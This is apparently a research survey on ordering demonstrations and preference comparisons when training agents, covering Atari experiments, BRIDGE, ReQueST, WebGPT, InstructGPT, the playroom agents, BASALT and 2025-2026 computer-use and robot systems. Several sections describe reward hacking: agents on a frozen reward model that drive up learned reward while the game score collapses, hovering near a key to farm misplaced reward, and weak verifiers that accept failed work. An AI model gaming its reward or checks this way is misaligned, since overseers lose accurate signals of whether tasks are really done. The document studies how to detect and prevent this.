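The demonstrations in these experiments were about 6,000 responses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable language model from Google. Human contractors might not write such consistent answers, so the results may overstate the value of demonstrations. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether a preference reward needs demonstrations, but they used a reward model that had already been trained on human preferences. Nobody compared the new models' answers during training, so the experiments left out the part of the 2018 setup in which an annotator keeps correcting the reward as the agent changes.

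## When each kind of feedback has to be collected

An expert can record demonstrations before the agent exists, because a recording of the expert's play stays accurate however long training takes. People can compare clips of the agent's own play only after the agent has played.

Comparisons also become less useful as training continues. The annotator's judgements still hold, but a reward model trained on them is reliable only for behaviour similar to the clips that were compared, and training keeps changing what the agent does. After a few million steps, the agent may reach screens that appear in none of the earlier clips, and some of the reward model's predictions there will be too high and others too low. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards behaviour with high predicted reward, so a model trained only on old comparisons is least reliable for the behaviour that training now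 favours.

### The 2018 timetable

Ibarz and colleagues collect 500 comparisons before the main loop and 6,300 during it. The rate falls roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the agent has played. It halves after 5 million steps, and by the end of training, at 50 million, it is an eleventh of what it was. With 6,300 comparisons to distribute, this works out at about 53 pairs per round of 100,000 steps at the start of the loop and about 5 at the end. The annotator has made a third of all the comparisons by the time the agent has completed a tenth of its training, and makes fewer than a quarter of them in the second half.

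The synthetic annotator answers after every round, which is a little under two hours of game time. The human annotators answered about every six hours of real time, and between sittings the agent played around 12 rounds, or about 22 hours of game time. At this pace a full run takes more than ten days, but the annotators work for only about nine hours of it. The first sitting of the main loop would have taken around 45 minutes and the last about five minutes.

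This timetable suits an agent whose behaviour changes most at the beginning. But if the agent finds a flaw in the reward model between two sittings, it can exploit the flaw for up to 22 hours of play before anyone sees a clip of the behaviour.

### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the comparisons stop. For each game, they froze the finished reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first agent in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. This happened even though the new agent had the finished reward model from its first step, while the first agent had to begin with a crude one.

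In those three games, the agent's total reward from the frozen model kept rising while its game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the model rewarded too highly, which is known as reward hacking.

Poor timing in the learned reward is one source of such errors. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned reward matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents could exploit the imprecision in some games. For example, suppose picking up a key should earn 1 point, but the reward model spreads the point over five steps, two of which come before the pickup. An agent that takes the key and moves on still earns 1 point in total, but one that hovers just short of the key earns 0.2 points for every step it stays there.

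Continuing to collect comparisons can correct this error. Once the agent hovers much of the time, many of the randomly chosen clips show it hovering. The annotator prefers clips in which the agent makes progress, and the reward model learns to score hovering lower. The program also recomputes the rewards of stored steps, so the agent's earlier hovering is scored lower too. Ibarz and colleagues liken the process to adversarial training, where one system deliberately searches for another's mistakes so that the other can learn from them. In some runs where comparisons continued, the game score still dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially when the annotator made many mistakes. The problem persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

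This correction works best for common exploits. If an exploit takes up 1% of the agent's play, it would appear in roughly one of the 105 or so clips in an early round of the main loop. The final rounds have only about 10 clips each, so it would appear about once in ten rounds. The annotator must also recognise it from a 1.7-second clip. If the annotator's own standard favours the behaviour, as with the submarine that never surfaced in Seaquest, more comparisons won't correct it.

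Ibarz and colleagues conclude that keeping a person in the training loop is effective against reward hacking in Atari games, and the evidence doesn't support a broader claim. The experiment stopped the comparisons and started a new agent at the same time, and the new agent may have reached situations that the first agent never visited and the reward model had never learned about. If the first agent had continued with a frozen reward, the damage might have been smaller or slower to appear. The agent's objective also didn't discourage behaviour that the comparisons hadn't covered, so the result doesn't rule out more cautious training on a fixed set of comparisons.

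### Searching only near the demonstrations

Demonstrations can supply some of that caution by limiting which policies the agent considers. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out mathematically how much this helps when demonstrations come first and comparisons follow during training. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, has three steps:

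1. It clones a policy from $n$ demonstrations, and uses the same recordings to estimate how the environment responds to each action.
2. It keeps only the policies that behave similarly enough to the clone.
3. In each round, it picks the two remaining policies whose comparison should be most informative, produces a trajectory from each, and has the annotator choose between them. It then updates its estimate of the reward and drops policies that can no longer be the best.

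Step 2 measures similarity with the Hellinger distance. If two policies produce a trajectory $\tau$ with probabilities $p(\tau)$ and $q(\tau)$, the square of the distance between them is

$$1 - \sum_{\tau} \sqrt{p(\tau)\,q(\tau)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same trajectory. Macuglia and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the expert's policy lies within a certain radius of the clone. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so 100 times as many demonstrations make it ten times smaller.

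They measure performance by regret. In each round, this is how far the two compared policies fall short of the best policy on average, and the regret $R_T$ adds up these shortfalls over $T$ rounds. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, they show that with high probability

$$R_T \lesssim \sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}.$$

The number $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action that the expert ever reaches at a given step.

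With 1,000 rounds of comparisons, a $\gamma_{\min}$ of 0.1 and 10 demonstrations, the two terms are about 68 and 32, for a total of 100. With 1,000 demonstrations, they are about 26 and 3, or just under 30 in total. So 100 times as many demonstrations reduce the bound by about 70%. The first term falls slowly because $n$ appears inside a logarithm, and it starts to fall quickly only once there are about as many demonstrations as comparisons. The bound is also worse when the expert makes some moves rarely. If one of those moves occurs in only one run in a thousand, the second term is ten times as large.

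The proof relies on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many situations and actions, and every run has the same length.
- The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, as in DemPref, with known limits on the size of the features and the weights.
- The annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with those weights.
- The set of policies under consideration includes the best one, and the set of possible environments includes the real one.
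- The probability $\gamma_{\min}$ is above zero.
- The demonstrations are independent runs of the best policy.

The most important assumption is the last one, that the expert already plays perfectly by the annotator's standard. For a fixed number of rounds, the regret bound falls to zero as $n$ grows, but this is unsurprising under that assumption. With enough recordings of perfect play, the clone is perfect too, and comparisons can't improve it. The assumption fails for the game tester who lost at Pong and for any expert the agent is supposed to outperform.

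The formula's constants are also large. At 90% confidence, it gives a radius above 1 for the smallest task in the experiments (five situations and four actions), even with 100,000 demonstrations. The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so a radius that large excludes no policies. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the benefit grows with more demonstrations than of how many demonstrations a designer needs.

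### How BRIDGE performed

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on two small tasks with a handful of situations, a simulated two-jointed arm, and a simulated four-legged walker. It had 2 to 30 demonstrations, all from trained or computed policies, and the true reward determined the answers to the comparisons. In all four tasks, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both behavioural cloning alone and a method that learned online from comparisons.

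For the two simulated bodies, the program built a list of candidate policies before the comparison rounds by adding small or large random changes to the cloned policy. The comparisons were used only to pick one candidate, and no policy was trained during those rounds. Both BRIDGE and the comparison-only method chose from candidates built this way, so even the comparison-only method benefited from the demonstrations. The experiments show that narrowing the list speeds up the choice, but they don't show whether the same approach would work for a large network that is still learning.

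Further tests varied one factor at a time. When the radius was too large, BRIDGE did little better than learning from comparisons alone. When it was too small, BRIDGE excluded the best candidates and could never recover them. Learning was also much faster with features designed to resemble the true reward than with generic ones, such as the average position and action.

The test with faulty demonstrations is the most informative for a designer. The researchers replaced some of the expert's actions on a small grid with random ones and measured what share of the policies stayed inside the boundary.

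| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

When the recordings were clean, more demonstrations kept narrowing the search. When 10% of the actions were random, going from 80 to 1,000 demonstrations made almost no difference, and at 20%, even 1,000 excluded hardly anything. A few recordings from a careful expert are therefore more useful than many from a careless one. Still, a boundary that excludes almost nothing does little harm, since the algorithm can still learn from comparisons.

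### Why a robot should see demonstrations before asking questions

In BRIDGE, the demonstrations have to come first because the method uses them to set its boundary. Bıyık and colleagues argue more generally for the same order, based on which questions the robot would ask.

Suppose a person wants a robot arm to move either quickly or slowly, and either close to the table or high above it. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to all four combinations. The person's demonstration clearly shows that she wants the arm low, but she is clumsy with the controls, so it gives no information about speed. If the robot waits until after the demonstration to ask a question, it will ask about speed, and a clear answer will settle the one remaining preference. If it asks before the demonstration, it has no reason to choose speed over height. Should it ask about height, the demonstration will only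 repeat the answer, and her speed preference will still be unknown.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that starting with demonstrations gives at least as much information in total as finishing with them. The robot has no influence over a demonstration, so the demonstration gives the same amount of information whenever it arrives. But the robot chooses its preference questions, and it can choose better ones when it knows more. More generally, they recommend using feedback that the robot can't influence before feedback that it can.

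The argument is clearly correct for a single question but less certain for several, because the robot picks each question as if it were the last, and picking the best question each time doesn't always produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that information gain gives no guarantee for choosing questions this way, but their proof seems to need one. A robot that asked its questions first could therefore occasionally find a better series by chance.

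In simulation, the robot's estimate of the reward was consistently but only slightly better when the demonstration came before the questions. The researchers gave the robot one demonstration and 15 questions in four tasks, with 100 simulated people for each. They used a single demonstration because the order would have mattered even less with more. Leaving out the demonstration worsened the estimate much more than changing the order did, especially in the first few questions.

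This argument doesn't apply to the Atari experiments, where the program chose clips at random and the demonstrations came first to make the clips more varied.

The same framework also gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. If the designer assigns each question a penalty, such as for the person's time, the robot should stop as soon as the best available question is worth less than its penalty. This is more principled than reducing the rate of questions on a fixed schedule. But it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that the robot learns something about every trajectory from each answer. In the Atari setup, the agent can start doing something new at any time, so a reward model that had enough comparisons may later need more.

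### Asking the expert during training

DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, addresses the compounding errors of behavioural cloning by consulting the expert again during training. In each round, the agent acts, the expert gives the right action for the situations the agent reached, and the policy trains on these corrections together with the earlier data. Macuglia and colleagues note that DAgger has a theoretical guarantee but object that it needs an expert who is always available, which is often impractical. Their own method uses preference comparisons to correct the cloned policy.

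An expert can record a complete run at any time, but can correct the agent's actions, as in DAgger, only after the agent has acted. An annotator can likewise compare the agent's behavior only after it has acted, so the 2018 timing doesn't follow simply from the difference between demonstrating and judging. A correction may also contain more information than a comparison, up to about four bits for a choice among 18 joystick actions.

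Corrections have to come from someone who can play well, and players may find it hard to say what they would have pressed in the middle of someone else's game. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* also pointed out that it is uncertain how much consulting the expert again helps. If the expert's time is scarce, it is reasonable to record a few runs at the start and leave the later corrections to cheaper annotators.

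### Judging behaviour before the agent produces it

The behaviour an annotator judges doesn't have to come from the agent being trained. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) have the user judge simulated behaviour, and train the agent only after the reward model is finished. Their method, ReQueST, first records a program acting at random in the environment. It uses these recordings to learn a simulator that predicts what happens after each action, then uses the simulator to construct trajectories for the user to label.

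Each trajectory $\tau$ is the solution to an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The term $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the simulator, and $\lambda$ controls how realistic the trajectory has to be. If $\lambda$ is zero, the program may construct scenes that make no sense to the user. If $\lambda$ is very high, the program shows only ordinary events, from which the reward model learns little.

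The function $J$ determines the purpose of the trajectory. Reddy and colleagues use four versions. One selects trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and another selects those least like anything the user has already labelled. A third selects those with the lowest predicted rewards, so that the user sees behaviour the model rates as dangerous, and the fourth selects those with the highest.

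This last search deliberately finds whatever the reward model rates most highly, which will include its worst overestimates. The agents with frozen reward models did the same by accident. Here the user sees the result and can correct it before any agent acts on it, so reward hacking provides training data.

In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one. With the earlier methods that Reddy and colleagues adapted for comparison, the reward model didn't learn about any unsafe states, and the agents failed 75% of the time. The method also worked in a car-racing game with images as input. In all these tests, a program simulated the user and labelled each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The researchers mention pairwise comparisons only as feedback the method could use in principle.

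*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later tested ReQueST in a three-dimensional environment with feedback from people. It reports about ten times fewer instances of unsafe behaviour than is typical with reinforcement learning. The number could approach zero if people can avoid unsafe behaviour while making the recordings the simulator learns from, and if those giving feedback can recognise situations that are unsafe or nearly so.

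The main weakness of this approach is the simulator. Random play in Montezuma's Revenge hardly gets anywhere, so a simulator trained on it could not reproduce the later rooms, and the user's labels would not cover them either. Reddy and colleagues suggest that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random recordings. The demonstrations would still come first, but the program would use them to learn how the environment works instead of which actions to copy.

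In the study with the real robot arm, DemPref also collected all its comparisons before policy training began, using trajectories from a planning program. This was possible because the researchers had a simulation of the arm and needed to learn only a few weights.

### Reusing comparisons collected once

A designer with no simulator may still have old preference comparisons. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study whether these can be enough on their own. In their setup, an existing policy has produced $n$ pairs of trajectories, and the annotator has compared each pair once. The learner can't collect more trajectories or request more comparisons.

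The algorithm handles this through pessimism. To evaluate a policy, it uses a reward model that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low score relative to the recorded behaviour. It then improves the policy under that estimate and repeats the process. A policy gains nothing from a trick that one reward model overrates if another model that fits the same comparisons gives the trick a low score.

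Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the comparison model, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. The number $C$ describes how well the recordings cover the best policy. For every situation and action, one divides how often the best policy gets there by how often the recorded policy does, and $C$ is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy makes a certain move in half of its runs and the recorded policy makes it in 5%, then $C$ is at least 10. The learner would need ten times as many comparisons as with perfectly matching data. With the other constants held fixed, a task twice as long would need 16 times as many.

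If the recordings never include an essential move, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens in Montezuma's Revenge when the comparisons use clips of an untrained agent, because the clips leave out most of the route. Recordings that include expert play would cover the route much better, so demonstrations could make a fixed set of comparisons more useful even if no policy ever copied the demonstrations.

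The result depends on further assumptions, including that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the learner's set of possible rewards contains the true one. Ren and Xie also show that good coverage isn't always enough when the goal itself is less forgiving. If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, and the label records only whether the run succeeded, the number of runs a learner needs can double with every additional step. (This result concerns success labels, not comparisons.)

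Ren and Xie's work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't establish that pessimism would have prevented the Atari agents' failure. It does limit what the frozen-reward experiment can prove. Those agents maximised a single reward model without pessimism, so their failure is strong evidence against that practice and weaker evidence against stored comparisons in general. In the basic recipe for language models, contractors make their comparisons before reinforcement learning begins, and the KL penalty provides a cruder form of caution than pessimism.

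### Which parts of the order are necessary

Annotators can only compare behaviour that already exists, but that behaviour can come from a planner, a learned simulator or an old recording, so comparisons don't always have to continue throughout training. They do have to continue when the policy can move beyond what earlier comparisons covered and nobody can predict where it will go, as was the case with the Atari agents. A designer who wants to finish the comparisons before training has to remove one of these conditions, either by searching for the reward model's errors in advance or by keeping the policy where the comparisons are reliable.

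Collecting the demonstrations at the start is mostly a convenience. The expert can record them all in one session, training starts from a better policy, and a robot that chooses its own questions can ask slightly better ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, the comparisons are useless until the agent has seen demonstrations, but the expert could still have recorded those demonstrations after training began.

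A designer could therefore let the agent start alone and call in the expert only if the annotator keeps seeing pairs of clips in which neither is better. In Pong, this would probably have saved the tester's time, and in Enduro, where the demonstrations lowered the agent's score, it would have avoided some of that loss. In the hardest games, the agent would have wasted some training before the expert arrived.

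## Results with language models, web browsing and virtual worlds

In most of the Atari runs, a program with access to the game score replaced the human annotator. Other researchers have had people provide both the demonstrations and the feedback, for tasks that have no score. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer questions by browsing the web. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to follow written instructions. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained agents to do what a person asks in a simulated playroom. Around the same time, the organisers of BASALT, a competition in the video game Minecraft, offered demonstrations and some hours of human feedback to any team that wanted to combine them.

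The table shows how much of each kind of data people supplied and how the agents trained on feedback compared with agents trained only by imitation. KAIROS is one of the BASALT teams.

| System | Demonstrations | Feedback | Result against imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | about 6,000 | about 21,500 comparisons | preferred 68% of the time when picking the best of 64 answers, 58% with reinforcement learning |
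| InstructGPT | responses to about 13,000 prompts | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | preferred 73% of the time |
| Playroom agents | recordings of people playing in pairs | 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes | about twice the success rate on a scripted test |
| KAIROS (BASALT 2022) | at least 361 hours of play | at most 10 hours | no gain |

### Answers that people can compare

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after screening them for how well they recognised sensitive and harmful material. These contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the model's answers and judged the finished models. Most of the ranked answers came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The comparisons therefore came in a few large batches, whereas the Atari annotators answered a little at a time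 throughout training.

With the largest model, the judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the imitation-only model 73% of the time, a lead of about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. People who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of the contractors who trained it.

WebGPT's leads over its own imitation model were smaller, about 0.75 points for picking the best of 64 answers and 0.32 for reinforcement learning. (The tasks and the baselines differ, so these numbers don't rank the two projects.)

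Some of InstructGPT's lead over the imitation model may come from extra computation and human labor. Training the largest version took about 12 times as much computation as training the imitation model, and the contractors spent many extra hours ranking answers. A fairer test would have given the imitation model more demonstrations, written in the same number of extra hours.

WebGPT's results allow a rough estimate of how many more demonstrations it would take to match the gains from comparisons. Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the imitation model's score by about 0.13, as measured by a reward model that Nakano and colleagues kept for evaluation. If that trend continued, matching the gain from reinforcement learning would take between five and six times as many demonstrations, or nearly 28,000 new ones. Matching the gain from choosing the best of 64 answers would take more than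 50 times as many. The 21,500 comparisons were probably a better use of people's time, since judging two finished answers should take less work than researching and writing one.

Like Ouyang and colleagues, Nakano and colleagues used people's judgements to improve the imitation model that served as their baseline. They used human evaluations and reward-model scores to set the number of passes through the demonstrations and the randomness of the model's answers. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. Researchers who tune their imitation model carelessly could therefore credit reinforcement learning with gains that better tuning would have produced. But the 58% doesn't include whatever the comparisons had already contributed to the baseline.

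### Picking the best of many answers

WebGPT works in a text-only browser. At each step, the model reads a description of the current page and issues a command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Once it has gathered enough quotations, it writes an answer that cites them. A language model trained only on ordinary text can't use the browser because it hasn't learned the format of these commands. So contractors recorded themselves answering questions through a graphical version of the same browser, and the model learned to predict their commands. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

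Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons made by other contractors and kept the rest for evaluation. They then tried two ways of using it. The first was reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in InstructGPT. In the second, the imitation model answered the same question 64 times, browsing afresh each time, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring answer. The second method leaves the policy learned from demonstrations unchanged and uses the comparisons only to choose among its answers.

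Selection did better, and adding reinforcement learning to it brought little further benefit. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sixty-four attempts use much more computation than one. The web is also unpredictable, and with many attempts the system can visit more sites and judge afterwards which were useful. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and from selection, so its scores may have been less reliable for the answers that reinforcement learning favoured. Reinforcement learning also makes the policy's answers more alike, which leaves less to choose from, and it has many more settings to tune than selection, which has hardly any.

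The reward model was trained on a limited range of behaviour, the same problem that ruined the Atari agents trained on a frozen reward. Selection suffers less from this because it only chooses among answers the imitation model would write anyway. But it needs a lot of computation for each answer, since every question takes 64 browsing sessions of up to 100 actions each. Reinforcement learning does most of its computation once, during training, and Nakano and colleagues found it somewhat useful when less computation was available for each answer.

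The best version of WebGPT needed demonstrations to get started and ended up slightly better than the people who gave them, with judges preferring its answers to theirs 56% of the time. No agent in the Atari table did both. Nakano and colleagues take this result as a sign that the comparisons were essential, because a perfect imitator would be expected to reach 50%. They concede that imitation alone might also pass 50% by averaging out the demonstrators' mistakes.

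### Marking progress in a playroom

In the playroom, one player instructs a second player to do tasks, such as putting a roll of tissue in the bathtub. The demonstrations were recordings of two people playing these roles. Episodes last five minutes, and each has its own room layout, conversation and tasks. Abramson and colleagues found that these differences made two episodes too hard to compare. Starting both from the same situation wouldn't have helped much, because long interactions soon diverge.

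Annotators watched one episode at a time and clicked on the moments when the second player made progress or a mistake. On average, an annotator made 14 marks per episode. A positive mark counts as preferring the situation after it to the situation before it, and a negative mark as the reverse. The reward model assigns a utility $U_t$ to the episode up to each time $t$. It learns from these preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utilities at two times in place of the scores of two clips. It is trained on pairs of times that have only positive or only negative marks between them. The agent's reward for each step is the change in utility, $r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$.

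Suppose the agent has to collect yellow fruit, and picking up a lemon raises the utility from 1.0 to 1.8. The agent's reward is the change in utility, 0.8. If it drops the lemon and the utility returns to 1.0, it loses 0.8, so repeating the two actions gains nothing. Standing next to the lemon also earns nothing as long as the utility stays constant. Rewarding changes in utility therefore stops the agent from earning reward by hovering near a key, though the reward model can still misjudge the utility.

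The demonstrations influenced nearly every part of training. Both the policy and the reward model started from a network that had learned to imitate people, and the reward model kept training to imitate them while it learned from the marks. The policy also kept training on the demonstrations during reinforcement learning, much as the Atari agent did. The reward model also learned from artificial mistakes, made by replacing an instruction or a spoken reply with one from another episode. Unlike the automatic labels in Atari, these examples don't rely on the assumption that people always play better than the agent.

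For practice, the program recreated a recorded episode and replayed the instructions while the agent acted freely. This avoids needing a person for every practice episode, but a recording can't answer the agent's questions.

The finished agent succeeded 89% of the time when people gave it instructions in live sessions, more than nine tenths of the human success rate in the same role. Abramson and colleagues also tested several explanations for why it did better than the imitation agent. On a scripted task of placing one object next to another, the imitation agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates on demonstrations. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled its success rate. An imitation agent more than twice the size still did worse than the agent with reinforcement learning. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on hand-written rewards for six such tasks did well on those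 tasks but badly when interacting with people.

These controls make it unlikely that the gain came from longer training, a larger network or reinforcement learning itself. But they don't show whether people would have helped more by recording new demonstrations than by annotating episodes. The annotated episodes amount to about 30,000 hours of play, and new demonstrations might have kept improving the agent even though repeated training on the old ones didn't. The gains were larger for moving around and handling objects than for answering questions.

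In the main experiment, annotators marked recordings of the imitation agent and of people before reinforcement learning began. In a smaller experiment, they also marked episodes after the agent had changed. People first asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes. Annotators marked these episodes, and a new agent trained on the resulting reward. Annotators then marked another 66,000 episodes played by that agent, and a third agent trained on a reward model fitted to both sets. Each agent was better than the one before, and the last scored better than people on the tower test. This agrees with the Atari evidence for collecting feedback on the agent's latest behaviour, but the last agent also had more than twice as much feedback. To separate the effect of newer feedback from that of more feedback, somebody would have to mark another 66,000 episodes of the original imitation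 agent and train on those.

### Minecraft tasks with no score

BASALT set four tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score: find a cave, build a waterfall and photograph it, pen a pair of animals, and build a house in the style of a village. Each came with a written description and human demonstrations but no reward. At the end, people watched videos of two agents and decided which had done the task better. Finalists also had to let the organisers retrain their agents, using up to four days of computation and ten hours of human feedback.

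*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams used those ten hours. The winning team, KAIROS, combined a navigation policy learned from demonstrations with hand-written rules and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. The runner-up's agent learned only from demonstrations.

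The team in third place rebuilt the 2018 Atari method but had no time to collect human comparisons. Instead, a program labelled every pair by fixed rules, ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above those of a random policy, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training the agent with it made no visible difference, and the team submitted the agent trained only by imitation. Human clips are probably easy to tell from random ones without any knowledge of the tasks. The Atari experiments used automatic labels in addition to an annotator's answers, and this result suggests that such labels can't replace those answers.

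The 2022 competition gave teams a better starting point, a network that could already move around in Minecraft. KAIROS, with several of the same members, now used both demonstrations and comparisons. Its new algorithm fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of videos of the agent, and trained the agent on that reward and the demonstrations together. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that KAIROS scored −0.36 on average, against −0.32 for the organisers' imitation baseline and −1.35 for random actions. KABasalt, another team that tried to combine demonstrations and comparisons, scored −0.38. The winner, which again relied on scripts and image classifiers, scored 0.73, and two human players scored 2.17 and 2.43.

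The small amount of feedback is one likely reason for the poor results. The organisers released over 600 hours of demonstrations, and the cleaned-up dataset, *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), contains 361 hours. Teams therefore had at least 36 hours of demonstrations for every hour of feedback. By contrast, in the longest Atari schedule, the comparisons took several times as long as the demonstrations.

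Each comparison also takes longer in Minecraft. The final judging took 273 hours for 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes each, including a questionnaire and a written explanation. At that rate, ten hours would yield about 110 comparisons across all four tasks. Simply choosing between two videos would be quicker, but still much slower than the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues estimate for Atari clips. Many answers would also be ties. Judges declared a tie in 28% to 44% of the 2022 comparisons, depending on the task, and in about 80% of the 2021 comparisons.

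Computing power was also limited to one older graphics card for all four tasks. BASALT is therefore good evidence that adding a few hours of comparisons doesn't automatically improve an agent trained by imitation, but only weak evidence about what a well-funded attempt could achieve.

### Who demonstrates and who judges in 2025 and 2026

Agents that operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard are as hard to judge as those in Minecraft. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), recordings of their work are long, visually detailed and ambiguous, so human annotation is difficult and expensive. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes computer-use agents that learn from automatic checks. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games and can learn from rewards given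 by Gemini, Google's language model. In robotics, the company Physical Intelligence uses human corrections in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025). The table lists these systems alongside DeepSeek-R1, whose makers brought back both demonstrations and preference comparisons after training a model without demonstrations.

| System | Demonstrations | Feedback on the agent's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | thousands of examples of reasoning | automatic checks, and 66,000 comparisons labelled by a language model |
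| NorthCUA | successful runs by agents | programs that check the result |
| SIMA 2 | mostly human gameplay | rewards from Gemini |
| $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ | demonstrations of robot tasks | corrections by human operators, and rewards |

NorthCUA's demonstrations come from agents attempting tasks set by an automated system. The system keeps the runs it judges successful, and the first training stage uses over four million steps from them. Another stage focuses on long workflows whose results passed a program's checks.

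Selecting runs in this way means the demonstrations also reflect a judgement about which runs were good. Suppose an agent tries a working plan in 10% of its attempts and a failing one in the other 90%. Training on all the attempts would teach the policy to keep those proportions, but training only on the successful ones teaches it to use the working plan every time. The trained policy can therefore outperform the agent that produced the demonstrations.

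The final stage is reinforcement learning with the same algorithm as DeepSeek-R1, and programs check the results. That algorithm needs both successes and failures, so the team first looks for tasks that the agent completes on only some attempts. After the fine-tuning on long workflows and the reinforcement learning, all three sizes of model improved on desktop and web tasks, according to the team's own measurements.

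In *CUA-Gym* (2026), by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's Qwen team, AI agents also decide what counts as success. One agent builds the starting state of a task and an example of the finished state. A separate agent reads only the task description and writes a program to check the result. The agents revise their work until the program can tell the two states apart.

A bad check can still pass that test. Suppose the task is to export a PDF with the overdue invoices highlighted. A program that checks only that a PDF exists would distinguish the finished state from the starting state, but it would also reward an agent that highlighted nothing. CUA-Gym also filters tasks by having language models vote on them and other agents attempt them, which may catch some of these errors.

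When a fixed program can't check everything that matters, an AI judge can inspect the result. In *VeriCUA* (2026), the judge can open files and scroll through documents after the agent has finished, to find evidence missing from the final screenshot. The judge is also trained with a version of the two-stage recipe. It first learns to imitate recordings of a stronger model's checks that reached correct verdicts, then improves through reinforcement learning, with programs grading its verdicts.

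Errors by such judges can be very harmful when successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs, and the judge accepts every success but also 30% of the failures. More than half of the accepted runs are then failures. If the judge accepts only 5% of the failures, they make up about 17% of the accepted runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports an improvement of roughly this size, from false-positive rates of 30% or more with earlier judges to between 1% and 8% with a new one. The researchers measured these rates against human labels, so people's judgements were still the standard, but they were used to test the judge rather than to train the agent directly.

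SIMA 2 is perhaps the closest successor to the playroom agents, which came from the same company. It also learns to follow instructions in virtual worlds by imitating recorded play, most of it supplied by people. But when it practises in an unfamiliar game, Gemini, rather than a person, sets the tasks and scores the attempts. SIMA 2 can learn new skills this way, though what it learns depends on how Gemini scores its attempts.

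### Robots that learn from corrections

People have a larger role in training robots. In Physical Intelligence's RECAP method, the robot first learns from demonstrations and then attempts the task by itself. A human operator watches and can take over the controls when something goes wrong. A takeover provides both a judgement that the robot was doing badly and a demonstration of what to do instead, whereas a preference comparison provides only a judgement. Abramson and colleagues had recorded similar interventions in the playroom, but annotators then marked those episodes like any others.

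RECAP also learns from the robot's unaided attempts. A value network predicts, at each moment, how well the attempt will turn out. If the attempt then goes better than predicted, the behaviour has a high advantage. The policy trains with a label that marks behaviour as good or not. When deployed, it receives the "good" label, so it produces the kind of behaviour that had a high advantage in training. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate.

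*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a robot model for handling objects on a desktop, trained over several rounds. In each round, the robot works with its latest policy until the operator takes over. The operator's corrections are added to the original demonstrations and earlier corrections, and the next policy trains on all of them. A later stage adds a version of RECAP, in which the value network learns from a wider set of runs, but the policy trains only on successful ones. The robot can then learn which situations tend to end badly without copying the actions that led to them.

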